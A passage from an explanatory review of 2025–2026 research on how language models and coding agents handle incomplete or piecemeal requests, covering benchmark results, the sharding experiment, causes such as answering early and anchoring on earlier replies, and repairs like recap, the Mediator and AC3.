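| Remove additional information | +0.7 | +0.2 to +1.9 |
| Remove motivation | −3.4 | −7.1 to −1.8 |

Only the desired behaviour had a large and consistent effect. Removing it caused a statistically significant loss in all four models. In further tests with the two DeepSeek models, adding it back raised the resolution rate by 6.4 to 10.4 points, whatever else the report contained. Style had no significant effect on any model. Neither the environment nor the steps to reproduce helped consistently, and MiMo V2.5 did significantly better without the environment.

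An agent can look up software versions in its container and can often reproduce a fault by running the code, but it cannot look up what behaviour the user wants instead. In one task from the documentation tool Sphinx, the sparse request describes a duplicate-term error triggered by terms that differ only in capitalisation. A developer could stop the error by treating "MySQL" and "mysql" as separate terms or by merging them, and the tests may accept only one of these fixes. A feature request usually states the desired behaviour, which may be why sparse descriptions did less harm on feature requests.

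The evidence that motivation matters is weaker. Removing it lowered the resolution rate of all four models, but only DeepSeek V4 Flash, which lost 7.1 points, showed a significant effect on its own. For the four models together, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 0.2 to 8.2 points, but a separate significance test gives p = 0.076.

The 8.0 points for desired behaviour may also overstate what an ordinary user would gain from adding a sentence. SWE-bench Pro gives each problem a list of requirements describing the behaviour its tests will check. Kim and colleagues merged this list into the description before sorting it, so some of the "desired behaviour" is probably closer to a test specification than anything a user would type. Still, for bug fixes, every model scored 3.8 to 6.1 points higher when the problem statement came with the desired behaviour than when it came with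 additional information, although developers supply the latter five times as often.

### Results for stronger models

Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time, and they list GPT-5.6, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 as omissions. Other researchers have tested strong models on incomplete requests, but none repeated this comparison of full and realistic versions of the same request.

The nearest equivalent is *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which agents built whole software projects from either a vague request or a full requirements document. Agents given a vague request could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 did best from vague requests, passing 38.2% of the test cases across 480 projects, and GPT-5.5 passed 37.2%. On a subset of 50 smaller projects, four of the six models, including these two, did best with the full document.

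Peng and colleagues also appended every recoverable answer to the vague request, which restored the missing information in scattered pieces. The same four models still did worse than with the full document, so part of the loss seems to come from fragmentation. But the researchers had also revised the full document after Opus 4.8 tried to build each project from it, which gave it another advantage.

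*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and three other models on 163 tasks with the original issue descriptions. It compared each description with the developers' eventual solution and found that the descriptions left an average of 4.5 requirements per task implicit. For example, one issue describes a program that wrongly strips spaces when it imports tab-separated files, but omits the requirement that the import of comma-separated files stay unchanged.

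Kimi K3 resolved 46.6% of the tasks, averaged over three agent programs, compared with 31.5% for all models. For most combinations of model and agent program, missing a requirement was the most common cause of failure and accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned each failed run to the earliest stage that went wrong, so a run that missed a requirement counts as a requirement failure even if the agent would have written faulty code anyway. Zhou and colleagues also did not run the same tasks with the requirements stated, so these percentages do not show how many runs failed because the requirements were left out.

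In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared full and incomplete versions of 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions. They made the goal, context or constraints of each task either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, each with four agent programs, and averaged the results over all the models.

- With an unclear goal, agents completed the task 57.2 percentage points less often. Some of them had stopped to ask a question, which nobody answered.
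- With unclear context, they used about 66,600 more tokens per run than with the full description.
- With unclear constraints, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information in all three cases, though the sizes of these effects depend heavily on the experimental design. Some of the available tools were restricted, and an agent that never learned of a prohibition could still break it. An agent that completes a task while breaking a rule is still a practical concern, because a user who sees the finished task has little reason to suspect a violation.

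In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), 11 models resolved 60.7% of tasks on average, but only 14.8% when they also had to prevent defects that the task did not mention. This standard is demanding because the projects' own maintainers found and fixed these defects only later. The gap reflects both missing information and the ordinary difficulty of foreseeing bugs. These results suggest that stronger models still miss unstated requirements, but they don't show whether a realistic request lowers such models' scores by more or less than 6.4 points.

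### When vaguer wording appears to help

Omitting a condition from a task does not always lower the score. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) compared HumanEval with LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench's competition problems include a long description, explicit limits, input and output formats, and worked examples. The researchers altered the tasks in three ways, by removing one constraint, replacing precise words with vaguer ones, and adding typing and formatting errors. Ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote one program for each version.

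Removing a constraint lowered scores by 11.8 points on HumanEval but only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. Vaguer wording lowered them by 7.1 and 0.2 points, respectively. Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy, because the examples and formats in a LiveCodeBench problem often repeat the missing information. By the definition used here, many of the altered problems are still fully specified. For example, one problem lost the words "distinct positive" from its description of an array of integers, but a careful reader can still work out that condition from the worked examples.

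The averages on LiveCodeBench are small, but many individual results changed, in both directions. The table counts these changes across all ten models, so a single task can be counted up to ten times in the same row.

| Alteration | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, constraint removed | 47 | 240 |
| HumanEval, vaguer wording | 79 | 195 |
| LiveCodeBench, constraint removed | 294 | 387 |
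| LiveCodeBench, vaguer wording | 411 | 429 |

To find out why removing a constraint sometimes helped, Akli and colleagues examined 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only after a constraint was removed. They concluded that in 21 cases the constraint had led the model to read its input in the wrong format, in 19 it had pointed the model towards an unsuitable algorithm, and in nine it had encouraged a buggy optimisation.

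One of the problems asks for the shortest journey that visits every city in a road network. The correct answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path through the network. In the worked example the roads total 9 and the longest path is 7:

2 × 9 − 7 = 11

The model's first program subtracted the length of the longest single road, 4, and got 14. After the researchers deleted the upper limit on road lengths, the model wrote the correct program. They suggest that the limit and a warning about large numbers in the example prompted the wrong formula.

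Akli and colleagues examined 52 cases in which vaguer wording improved Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's results. Renamed variables accounted for 14 of them, and more general terms for another 14. In one problem about exchanging currencies between countries, the model worked backwards through the list of countries and got 3 instead of 5. When the description used "resources" and "entities" instead, the model worked forwards and got the right answer. They believe that familiar words had triggered memorised but unsuitable solutions. If so, a similar effect might contribute to the gains from recasting problems as narratives.

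### How much of the improvement is chance

These explanations are plausible, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing which programs had passed. Akli and colleagues call their study exploratory and say that controlled experiments are needed to confirm the causes. The model they examined for vaguer wording, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, was also the most favourable case, because it had the highest ratio of improvements to losses of the ten models on LiveCodeBench.

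Formatting errors are a useful comparison because they don't change a task's meaning. Subtracting the LiveCodeBench counts in the table from the study's overall totals leaves 296 improvements and 338 losses, apparently from formatting errors alone. Removing a constraint produced 294 improvements, so it repaired failed programs no more often than formatting errors did. Each model wrote its single most likely program, and almost any change to the text can make a borderline case pass or fail.

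Broken and repaired programs nearly balanced on LiveCodeBench partly because the problems are difficult. The models solved only 24% of them from the original text, so there were about three times as many failing programs as passing ones. Removing a constraint broke 15% of the passing programs and repaired just under 4% of the failing ones. On HumanEval, where the models solved 73% of the problems from the original text, it broke 20% and repaired 11%.

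As evidence that some improvements are systematic, Akli and colleagues point to tasks that improved in at least two models. There were 69 of these for vaguer wording and 27 for removed constraints. Some would occur by chance. Let pᵢ be the share of the 1,055 tasks on which model i improved. If the models improved on random tasks, independently of one another, the expected number of tasks with two or more improvements would be

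1,055 × [1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) − Σ pᵢ Π(1 − pⱼ)]

where the last product runs over all models except i. The two terms after the 1 are the chances of no improvement and of exactly one. The result is about 58 tasks for vaguer wording and 31 for removed constraints, close to the observed 69 and 27. The true chance level is probably higher, because improvements can occur only on tasks that a model first failed and is nearly able to solve, which makes overlaps more likely.

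On the 69 tasks, improvements outnumber losses by 154 to 50, largely because a task needed two improvements to be selected. It would be fairer to select the improved tasks using half of the models and count the gains and losses in the other half. A few of the improvements may well be real, but without such a test, the study gives little reason to expect that leaving out a constraint will help.

A missing constraint clearly hurt GPT-5-mini, one of the stronger models. Without the constraint, it solved 65 LiveCodeBench tasks that it had failed with the full description, but failed 105 that it had solved, so its score fell from 52.5% to 48.5%. If gains and losses were equally likely, a gap that large would occur less than once in 300 trials.

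## What happens when conditions arrive over several messages

Models do much worse when a user adds a missing condition in a later message than when one prompt includes all the conditions. The main evidence is the experiment by Laban and colleagues that supplied the snowball example. Other groups have since repeated it with newer models but disagree about the cause.

### How the sharding experiment works

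Sharding means splitting a fully specified instruction into pieces that a simulated user reveals one message at a time. Laban and colleagues prepared about 600 instructions in four steps.

1. A language model divides the instruction into segments that do not overlap. Instructions with fewer than three segments drop out.
2. The model rewords each segment as something a person might say and puts the overall goal first.
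3. A model attempts the original instruction ten times, a bulleted list of the pieces ten times and a shuffled list ten times. The instruction stays only if both lists score at least 80% as high as the original.
4. Two of the researchers review every instruction by hand, editing or rejecting pieces that a user would be unlikely to say.

GPT-4o-mini then plays the user. It sees all the pieces and the conversation so far, and in each message it reveals at most one piece, choosing the one that fits best. If the tested model asks whether any snowballs melt, the simulated user can answer. The tested model is not told that more details are coming. A program extracts and scores each answer it attempts, and the conversation ends when an attempt is correct or the pieces run out. Only the best attempt counts, which favours conversations over single prompts because a single prompt gives the model only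 one try.

The researchers compared three conditions: the original instruction (full), the bulleted list in a single prompt (concatenated), and the conversation (sharded). They ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations. The models ranged from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of early 2025.

### How much performance falls

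The table averages the published scores, out of 100, over all the models that attempted each task.

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Calls to software tools | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| School maths problems | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Captions for tables | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summaries of many documents | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

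Sharded scores were lower than full scores in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. On average, models lost 39% of their full score, as mentioned earlier.

Concatenated prompts kept 95.1% of the original prompts' performance. They contain the same reworded pieces as the conversations, so for most models, spreading the pieces over several messages lowers performance far more than breaking up the wording does. This result does not show that broken-up wording is harmless in general, because the researchers had already rejected instructions that scored badly as a list. But that filter also largely rules out lost information as the reason performance fell in the sharded conversations.

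Smaller models lost more from the wording. Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-13B and Claude 3 Haiku kept only 86–92% of their full-instruction scores on concatenated prompts. The coding task was also an exception, with about 30% of its average loss already present in the concatenated condition. Llama-3.3-70B scored 72.0 on full coding instructions, 52.7 on concatenated ones and 51.6 in conversation, so almost all of its loss came from the wording.

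Some tasks show no loss. When each message added two more sentences of a German document to translate, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did at least as well as when they received the whole document at once. Each new pair of sentences leaves the earlier translation intact, whereas the melting rate changes Jay's entire answer. Laban and colleagues therefore expect losses mainly when a task has several conditions and each can alter the whole solution. They also expect larger losses when the model must write new text than when it only picks out an answer. However, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a loss in question answering too, with and without a search system that supplied documents. Splitting a question also changed which documents the search found, even though the question's meaning stayed the same.

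### Aptitude and unreliability

An average of 60% can come from a model that always solves the same six problems out of ten, or from one that solves every problem six times out of ten. To separate these cases, Laban and colleagues took the ten scores S for each instruction and calculated

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

They then averaged both measures over the instructions. Aptitude is the score on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between the scores on a good run and a bad one. The model that always solves the same six problems has an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. The model that solves every problem six times out of ten scores 100 on both measures, because it has both successful and failed runs on each problem.

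Aptitude fell by 16% on average from the full to the sharded condition, while unreliability rose by 112%, from about 24 points to 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83 in a good run and 70 in a bad one with full instructions, but 71 and 20 in conversation. Llama-3.1-8B was already erratic with full instructions, and its unreliability rose only from 49 to 56. Stronger models are more reliable when given a single prompt, but this advantage almost disappears in conversation.

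Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly lose consistency rather than ability. Part of this result comes from how they measure aptitude and unreliability. Four of the six tasks are scored pass/fail, so two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100, and two failures bring the 10th percentile down to 0. If a model's chance of success fell from 95% to 60% on every problem, its aptitude would stay close to 100 and its unreliability would rise to about 95. The figures do show that a model that fails in one conversation often succeeds in another about the same problem.

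### Two messages are enough

Real users rarely reveal one small fact at a time, so Laban and colleagues also tried coarser splits. They divided each of 31 instructions into one to eight pieces. The table shows the 90th-percentile score (a good run) and the 10th-percentile score (a bad run).

| Messages | GPT-4o, good run | GPT-4o, bad run | GPT-4o-mini, good run | GPT-4o-mini, bad run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
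| 1 | 100 | 81 | 90 | 58 |
| 2 | 87 | 38 | 68 | 23 |
| 8 | 90 | 19 | 69 | 13 |

The largest drop comes when going from one message to two. The researchers infer that the number of pieces matters little and that models are reliable only when given everything at once. But GPT-4o's bad runs were worse with eight messages than with two, so finer splits do seem to add some harm. The chosen instructions also had eight conditions each, compared with three to five for a typical one, so a simple request split into two messages may suffer less.

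Another test varied the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. At temperature 0, a model nearly always picks the most probable word. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability on full instructions from 17.8 to 2.8, but in conversation only from 41.0 to 31.8. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability in conversation did not improve. Even when the simulated user was also set to temperature 0, both models' unreliability remained at about 30. Commercial models do not always give the same reply to the same input at this setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

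### Four proposed causes

Laban and colleagues searched the conversations for behaviour that accompanied low scores and found the largest difference in when the model first attempted an answer. On the coding and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. An early answer has to rest on guesses, which may conflict with what the user says later. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of answering early, because a correct answer ends the conversation and so a successful first attempt always falls on the last turn. Telling GPT-4o that details might be missing and that it could ask for them raised its average score by only about one point.

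Models also seemed to patch their earlier attempts instead of starting over. By the end of a conversation, their answers were 20–300% longer than answers to single prompts. Even the correct programs were 27% longer.

A third problem is that models appear to neglect what the user said in the middle of a conversation. The summary task makes this visible because each message brings new documents and the model has to cite its sources. After eight messages, 20% of the citations referred to documents from the last message and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third.

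The fourth proposed cause is long replies. On five of the six tasks, conversations with the longest replies scored lower than those with the shortest, perhaps because a long reply contains more assumptions. This might explain why the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the other models, since their replies were about a third longer.

All four findings are correlations. For example, a model might write long replies because it is already confused, or a hard problem might cause both overlong answers and wrong ones.

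### Three explanations of the loss

Laban and colleagues attribute the loss to unreliable models that go wrong and do not recover. This describes the failures well but does little to explain why a model cannot recover when the user later supplies the right information.

Liu and colleagues attribute models' errors in these conversations to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret their messages. They consider early guesses reasonable, because training rewards helpful replies and penalises evasive ones. But when a user continues without objecting to a wrong guess, the model treats the silence as approval, even though the user means that something is still missing. Liu and colleagues therefore propose that a separate model, the Mediator, restate the request before it reaches the model that solves the task.

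The third explanation is that a model's own replies anchor its later ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) calls this context pollution. Suppose a model tells Jay that he needs 3 hours and is then told about the melting. It could keep the 3 hours, calculate that 24 snowballs melt in that time, and add 1.2 hours to replace them, giving 4.2 hours. A model given the complete problem would first subtract the melting rate from the rate at which Jay makes snowballs and get 5 hours.

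Huang and colleagues tested this on sharded maths problems by replacing the model's earlier replies with a placeholder, and accuracy partly recovered. They also looked for context pollution in 150 real chatbot conversations, using GPT-5.2 to write the replies and another model to judge them. The judge found it in 104 of 729 replies (about 14%). In one example, a user asks for a different method of plotting data, and the model carries over a setting that suited only the old method.

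When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 flagged cases they retested disappeared. This suggests that the content of the replies matters more than their length, but the result was almost guaranteed because a model cannot carry over an error that is no longer in the conversation.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) states the idea formally. If U is everything the user has said and A is everything the model has replied, then on average

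P(correct | U, A) < P(correct | U)

The paper proposes a repair called AC3, and a finding made while building it supports the anchoring explanation. A separate model extracted the user's requirements from the conversation. When it could see the earlier replies, the final answers on two of three sharded tasks were worse than with no repair. Telling it to rely only on what the user had said did not solve the problem.

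The inequality holds only if the user's messages contain everything the next answer needs. If a user asks the model to shorten the second paragraph of its draft, removing the draft makes the task impossible.

### How much do earlier replies explain?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the most direct test of anchoring. In 2,973 finished sharded conversations with five models, they replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged" and had the same model regenerate the last one. Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100. The average gap between full and sharded scores was about 18.6 points, so replacing the earlier replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

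This may understate the effect. Li and colleagues kept the user's messages unchanged, including some that responded to replies that were no longer there. An earlier draft may also have been useful for the captions and summaries. In a smaller sample of 264 conversations, the gain was 6.9 points, and was almost the same when the replacement text matched the length of the original replies.

A single reply sometimes had a large effect on the result. Li and colleagues chose 237 conversations that had produced worse results than the full instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. On the pass/fail tasks, 48.4% of the conversations had at least one replacement that turned a failure into a pass.

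Luck could account for much of this. Each conversation had about six replies to replace, and every replacement made the model write the rest of its side again. If a rewritten conversation had a 10% chance of succeeding anyway, the chance of at least one success in six would be

1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%

To check for this, Li and colleagues also replayed some of the Qwen3-14B conversations unchanged. Replacing a reply helped more than replaying alone, so some of the improvement came from the replacement.

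Anchoring therefore seems to be one cause among several. When the replies are blanked out, the model receives almost the same user text as in a concatenated prompt, yet on average most of the loss remains. Perhaps models give too much weight to the latest message, or treat each message as a new request instead of part of one task. The neglect of middle messages fits this idea, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

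### Can larger or better-trained models avoid the loss?

Liu and colleagues claim that neither scale nor better training can close the gap, because the user's words leave the intent uncertain. But their test conversations provide all the necessary information by the end, and models do well when given the same information in a list.

They also say that the models in Laban and colleagues' experiment, large and small, all show a "relative performance degradation" of about 60%. That figure appears to be the share of performance the models kept, which was 61%, so the loss was about 39%. They are roughly right that the loss was similar across models. The five weakest models kept 57% of their full scores on average and the five strongest 62%, so better models had only a slight advantage in that generation.

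Reruns on newer models give a mixed picture. Liu and colleagues repeated four of the tasks, with these average scores:

| Model | Full | Sharded | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 64% |

GPT-5.2 is much stronger than GPT-4o-mini but kept less of its score. DeepSeek's reasoning model kept over 80% of its score on maths and about 80% on code, but less than half on database queries and tool calls.

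Li and colleagues, who used all six tasks, found smaller losses. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. The two newest models lost the least, although Li and colleagues warn that a high score on single prompts does not predict a small loss in conversation. Their figures are not comparable with those from Laban and colleagues' original experiment, which used a higher temperature and counted the best attempt instead of the last. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in that experiment.

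*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against Liu and colleagues' claim. Chen and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on sharded maths problems. In the first stage, the models learned to wait or ask for details while information was missing. This made them too hesitant, so the second stage trained each model to match a copy of itself, with no stronger model supplying answers. The copy saw all the pieces in a single list, while the model being trained received them over several messages, and training moved its word probabilities towards the copy's.

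Before training, the models lost at least 31% of their score when details arrived over several messages. Afterwards, they reached 92–100% of their original single-prompt score on new maths problems, closing 75–100% of the gap. With a little further training, they also recovered most of the loss on database queries and tool calls. The models were small, and they were trained on the same kind of conversation as the test, in which every missing detail eventually arrives. Still, the gap is not an unavoidable result of how users express themselves, because training can nearly close it.

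### How realistic is the simulated user?

Laban and colleagues believe that their experiment understates the problem. Their simulated user states the goal in the first message, never revises the request and eventually supplies every condition. Real people often behave differently. In a study that Laban and colleagues cite, participants received complete questions and had to get them answered through a chat window. They passed on the whole question only 34% of the time. A real conversation may therefore be both fragmented and incomplete.

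In other ways the simulation is harsher than real life. The simulated user rarely corrects a mistake. If the model answers 3 hours, a real Jay might reply that this is too short, but the simulated user usually just adds the next fact. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* prints instructions that describe a simulated user as "inherently lazy" and tell it to give as little information as possible.

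Liu and colleagues also object that the original experiment revealed the pieces in random order, but its published version describes a simulated user that picks the most fitting piece. Liu and colleagues still found large losses when they put the pieces in a logical order, so random order cannot be the main cause.

Sharding also represents only one kind of conversation. In the real conversations Huang and colleagues studied, 36.4% of the user's messages made sense on their own, and users often changed the subject. The 39% loss on sharded tasks therefore can't be assumed to apply to a typical chat.

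Evidence from real conversations is harder to interpret. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on medical questions and follow-up questions from real patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's from 58.2 to 50.2. But a follow-up is a new question, and it may be harder than the one before it.

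## Rebuilding the full request from a conversation

By the end of a sharded conversation, the user has stated every condition, and most models do well when given the same conditions as a single list. The obvious fix is consolidation, gathering the conditions from the conversation into one statement of the task. Most of the methods below do this in some form, but they differ in the text they give the solver.

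| Repair | What the solver sees |
|---|---|
| Recap | The whole conversation, then a last message restating every condition |
| Snowball | The whole conversation, with each user message repeating all earlier conditions |
| Assistant omission | The user's messages without the model's replies |
| Mediator | One rewritten request and no conversation |
| AC3, adding | The whole conversation and an analysis of it |
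| AC3, replacing | The restated task, any earlier work that seems correct, and the latest user message |

### Repeating the conditions

Laban and colleagues tested recap and snowball on the four tasks they score as pass or fail: code, database queries, tool calls and maths. With recap, Jay's five messages arrive as before, then a sixth restates them all and the model gets one more attempt. With snowball, each new message also repeats all the earlier ones.

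The share of the loss that a repair recovers is

(repaired score − sharded score) / (full score − sharded score)

For GPT-4o with recap, this is (76.6 − 59.1) / (93.0 − 59.1), or 52%.

| Model | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Recap | Snowball | Recovered by recap | Recovered by snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 | 44% | 31% |

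Laban and colleagues report that snowball recovers 15–20% of the lost performance. Their scores for GPT-4o fit that range, but their scores for GPT-4o-mini give 31%. Recap works better with both models but is less practical, because a real system does not know which message will be the user's last.

The recap message contains the same conditions as the concatenated prompt, yet GPT-4o scored 14.3 points lower with recap. The main difference is that the model can still see the old conversation. GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of sharded conversations, and the gain of 17.5 points means that recap rescued about 43% of those failures. A fresh prompt should rescue many more. GPT-4o fails on only 9.1% of concatenated prompts, so even if all those failures fell on problems that it had also failed in conversation, a fresh list would solve at least

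1 − 9.1 / 40.9 = 78%

of the failed problems. Laban and colleagues accordingly advise users to start again when a conversation goes wrong. They suggest asking the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and pasting the result into a new conversation. One weakness of this advice is that the model writing the summary has just read its own mistakes.

### The Mediator

In Liu and colleagues' method, a Mediator reads the conversation, including the solver's replies, and writes one complete request in the user's voice. The solver receives only that request, without the old conversation. Because the test conversations state every condition, the Mediator's request is essentially a restating rewrite.

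The Mediator follows rules that another model, the Refiner, derives from examples. Each example contains a conversation in which the solver failed and a single prompt from which it solved the same problem. The Refiner looks for differences between the two that recur across examples, then writes a short numbered list of rules for the Mediator's prompt. Neither model needs further training. Liu and colleagues used five problems from each task as examples and excluded them from the test.

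In real use, the pairs would come from a user's own history, since people often rephrase a failed request until it works. In the experiments, the successful prompt was the original benchmark question, so the Refiner learned what a well-formed benchmark question looks like. One set of rules requires the Mediator to take numbers only from the user's messages, put the starting conditions first and the question last, and drop words such as "actually". These rules are sensible for rewriting anyone's request, so they do not show that the Mediator can learn an individual's habits, which it should do under Liu and colleagues' theory.

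| Model | Sharded | With Mediator | Full | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 91.1 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 60.8 | 81.9 | 94.7 | 62% |

Liu and colleagues report a full score of 92.7 for GPT-5.2, but their four task scores average 91.1. The Mediator also made results steadier, reducing the average difference between a problem's best and worst score over five runs by 14 to 17 points. With GPT-4o-mini, the Mediator recovered more of the loss than recap or snowball did, although the two experiments ordered the pieces differently.

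Much of the improvement came from tool calls, where scores rose by 40 to 46 points. On the other three tasks, the average gain was 13 to 19 points, depending on the model. The tool-call gain may partly reflect how the benchmark scores answers. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* points out that a model may reasonably leave out calls it made earlier in the conversation, but the benchmark expects the complete set in one answer. This problem doesn't arise when a solver receives a single rewritten request, because it has made no earlier calls.

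Liu and colleagues also compared the Mediator with two simpler ways of helping GPT-4o-mini use the conversation. A plain summary raised the average score only from 53.6 to 54.7 and lowered the database score from 52.5 to 44.9. Mem0, a memory system that stores facts from a conversation and retrieves the relevant ones, raised the average to 56.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that forgetting is not the main problem, which is plausible because the solver's input already contained every fact. Giving the Mediator the raw example pairs instead of the Refiner's rules worked about as well but used 3.6 times as many tokens.

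### AC3

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* proposes a fix called AC3 (Agentic Conversation Context Curation). Before the solver replies, a separate model, the analyser, works in two steps, and AC3 then edits what the solver will see.

1. The analyser reads the user's messages and the system's standing instructions, but none of the solver's replies. It writes a single statement of the task, keeping exact numbers and using the latest version of any condition that the user has changed.
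2. The analyser reads the whole conversation and compares the solver's earlier work with that statement. It lists what is correct and what conflicts with the user's requirements.
3. AC3 edits the conversation in one of three ways. Augment adds the analysis to it. Reset replaces it with the task statement, the work listed as correct and the latest user message. Rewrite has a model compose a new context from the analysis and the old conversation.

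In Jay's case, the first step would produce the complete snowball problem, and the second would find that the earlier answer of 3 hours ignores the melting. Augment would point this out but leave the wrong answer in the conversation, while Reset would remove it. Reset and Rewrite act only if the second step finds a problem, which it did on 94–99% of the turns it analysed in sharded conversations. The default version, Gated Reset, usually skips the first two user messages and resets a conversation at most three times.

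The main test used GPT-5-mini as both solver and analyser. The researchers replayed finished sharded conversations and regenerated only the final reply, so every method started from the same history. For comparison, they included ERGO, an earlier method that rewrites the user's messages when the solver's next-word predictions become unusually uncertain.

| Repair | Maths | Code | Database | Tool calls |
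|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 15.8% | 4.0% | 34.8% |
| Assistant omission | 85.0% | 73.7% | 32.0% | 82.6% |
| All pieces in one message | 80.0% | 68.4% | 32.0% | 87.0% |
| ERGO | 80.0% | 43.9% | 12.0% | 43.5–52.2% |
| AC3 Augment | 80.0% | 52.6% | 32.0% | 47.8% |
| AC3 Reset | 75.0% | 57.9% | 48.0% | 52.2% |
| AC3 Gated Reset | 80.0% | 64.4% | 38.7% | 61.3% |

The large rise from 15.8% to 64.4% on code comes from 19 problems that the researchers chose because GPT-5-mini tended to fail them. For each task, they kept problems that the model had failed in at least 60% of its earlier runs, then took up to 25 with the highest failure rates. This selection makes the starting score very low and exaggerates the gain, because some of the failures were bad luck and would have gone away on a fresh attempt. On all 100 code problems, Reset raised the score from 83.0% to 92.0%, which is still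 a useful gain because it removes about half of the failures.

The researchers also ran all 107 database problems with GPT-5.4-mini.

| What the solver received | Score | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched conversation | 56.1% | – |
| All pieces in one message | 63.6% | 20% |
| User's messages only (assistant omission) | 69.2% | 34% |
| AC3 Reset | 75.7% | 51% |
| Original question in one prompt | 94.4% | 100% |

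Putting all the pieces in one message recovered only a fifth of the loss, which suggests that much of the loss on this task comes from the wording of the pieces. This may explain why AC3 did better than simply dropping the replies. Its analyser has access to the database layout when it rewrites the pieces into a clear specification.

In a larger test with three other solvers, 47% of the analyser's maths analyses went beyond restating the problem and contained the answer. AC3 brought no gain on the maths problems where the analysis did not contain the answer. On code and database queries, at most 1% of the analyses contained the answer, and AC3 still brought gains of 30.2 points on the remaining code problems and 26.0 points on the remaining database queries. These gains are better evidence than the maths results that restating a task helps.

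### Keeping earlier mistakes out of the rewrite

AC3 performs much worse if the model that extracts the task is given the solver's replies. The table shows the size of the drop for Augment with GPT-5-mini on the selected problems.

| How the analyser works | Maths | Code | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts the task from user messages, then checks the replies | 80% | 53% | 32% |
| Sees the replies while extracting the task | 40% | 11% | 8% |
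| Sees everything and does both steps at once | 55% | 21% | 4% |
| No repair | 60% | 16% | 4% |

If the solver has assumed that no snowballs melt, an extractor that reads its reply may write that assumption into the task statement. The second step then treats the statement as what the user wants, so it can't catch the mistake. This would explain why doing both steps at once worked better on maths and code than doing them separately when the extractor could see the replies. These are single runs on 19 to 25 problems, so the smaller differences mean little, but the drops from 80% to 40% and from 53% to 11% are too large to dismiss.

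Telling the extractor to rely only on the user's words did not solve the problem, so asking a confused model to consolidate its own conversation may not work well. Copying the user's messages into a new conversation by hand is probably safer. The Mediator also receives the solver's replies, and it might do even better with only the user's messages.

The same problem may explain why the plain summary helped so little in Liu and colleagues' test. In the AC3 experiments, database scores fell from 56.1% to between 47.7% and 53.3% when a model condensed each conversation faithfully. A faithful summary preserves any mistakes in the conversation, and in 340 summaries the condensing model did not point out any of the solver's errors.

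The second step of AC3 may not be needed for self-contained tasks. In one test, adding only the task statement to the conversation scored 63% on code and 40% on database queries, compared with 53% and 32% for the full analysis. Reset also does little to separate good work from bad. The researchers regenerated the final answer with and without each passage in the solver's replies to measure its effect. Most passages made little difference, but a few did serious harm. Reset removed all seven harmful passages in the final sample, but it kept only 5 of the 66 passages overall. Its gains therefore come from starting again with a clear task statement.

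AC3 adds two or three model calls to every turn it analyses. Chen and colleagues instead trained the solver to handle scattered conditions itself, but that requires access to the model's weights, which users of commercial models do not usually have.

### When the task depends on earlier replies

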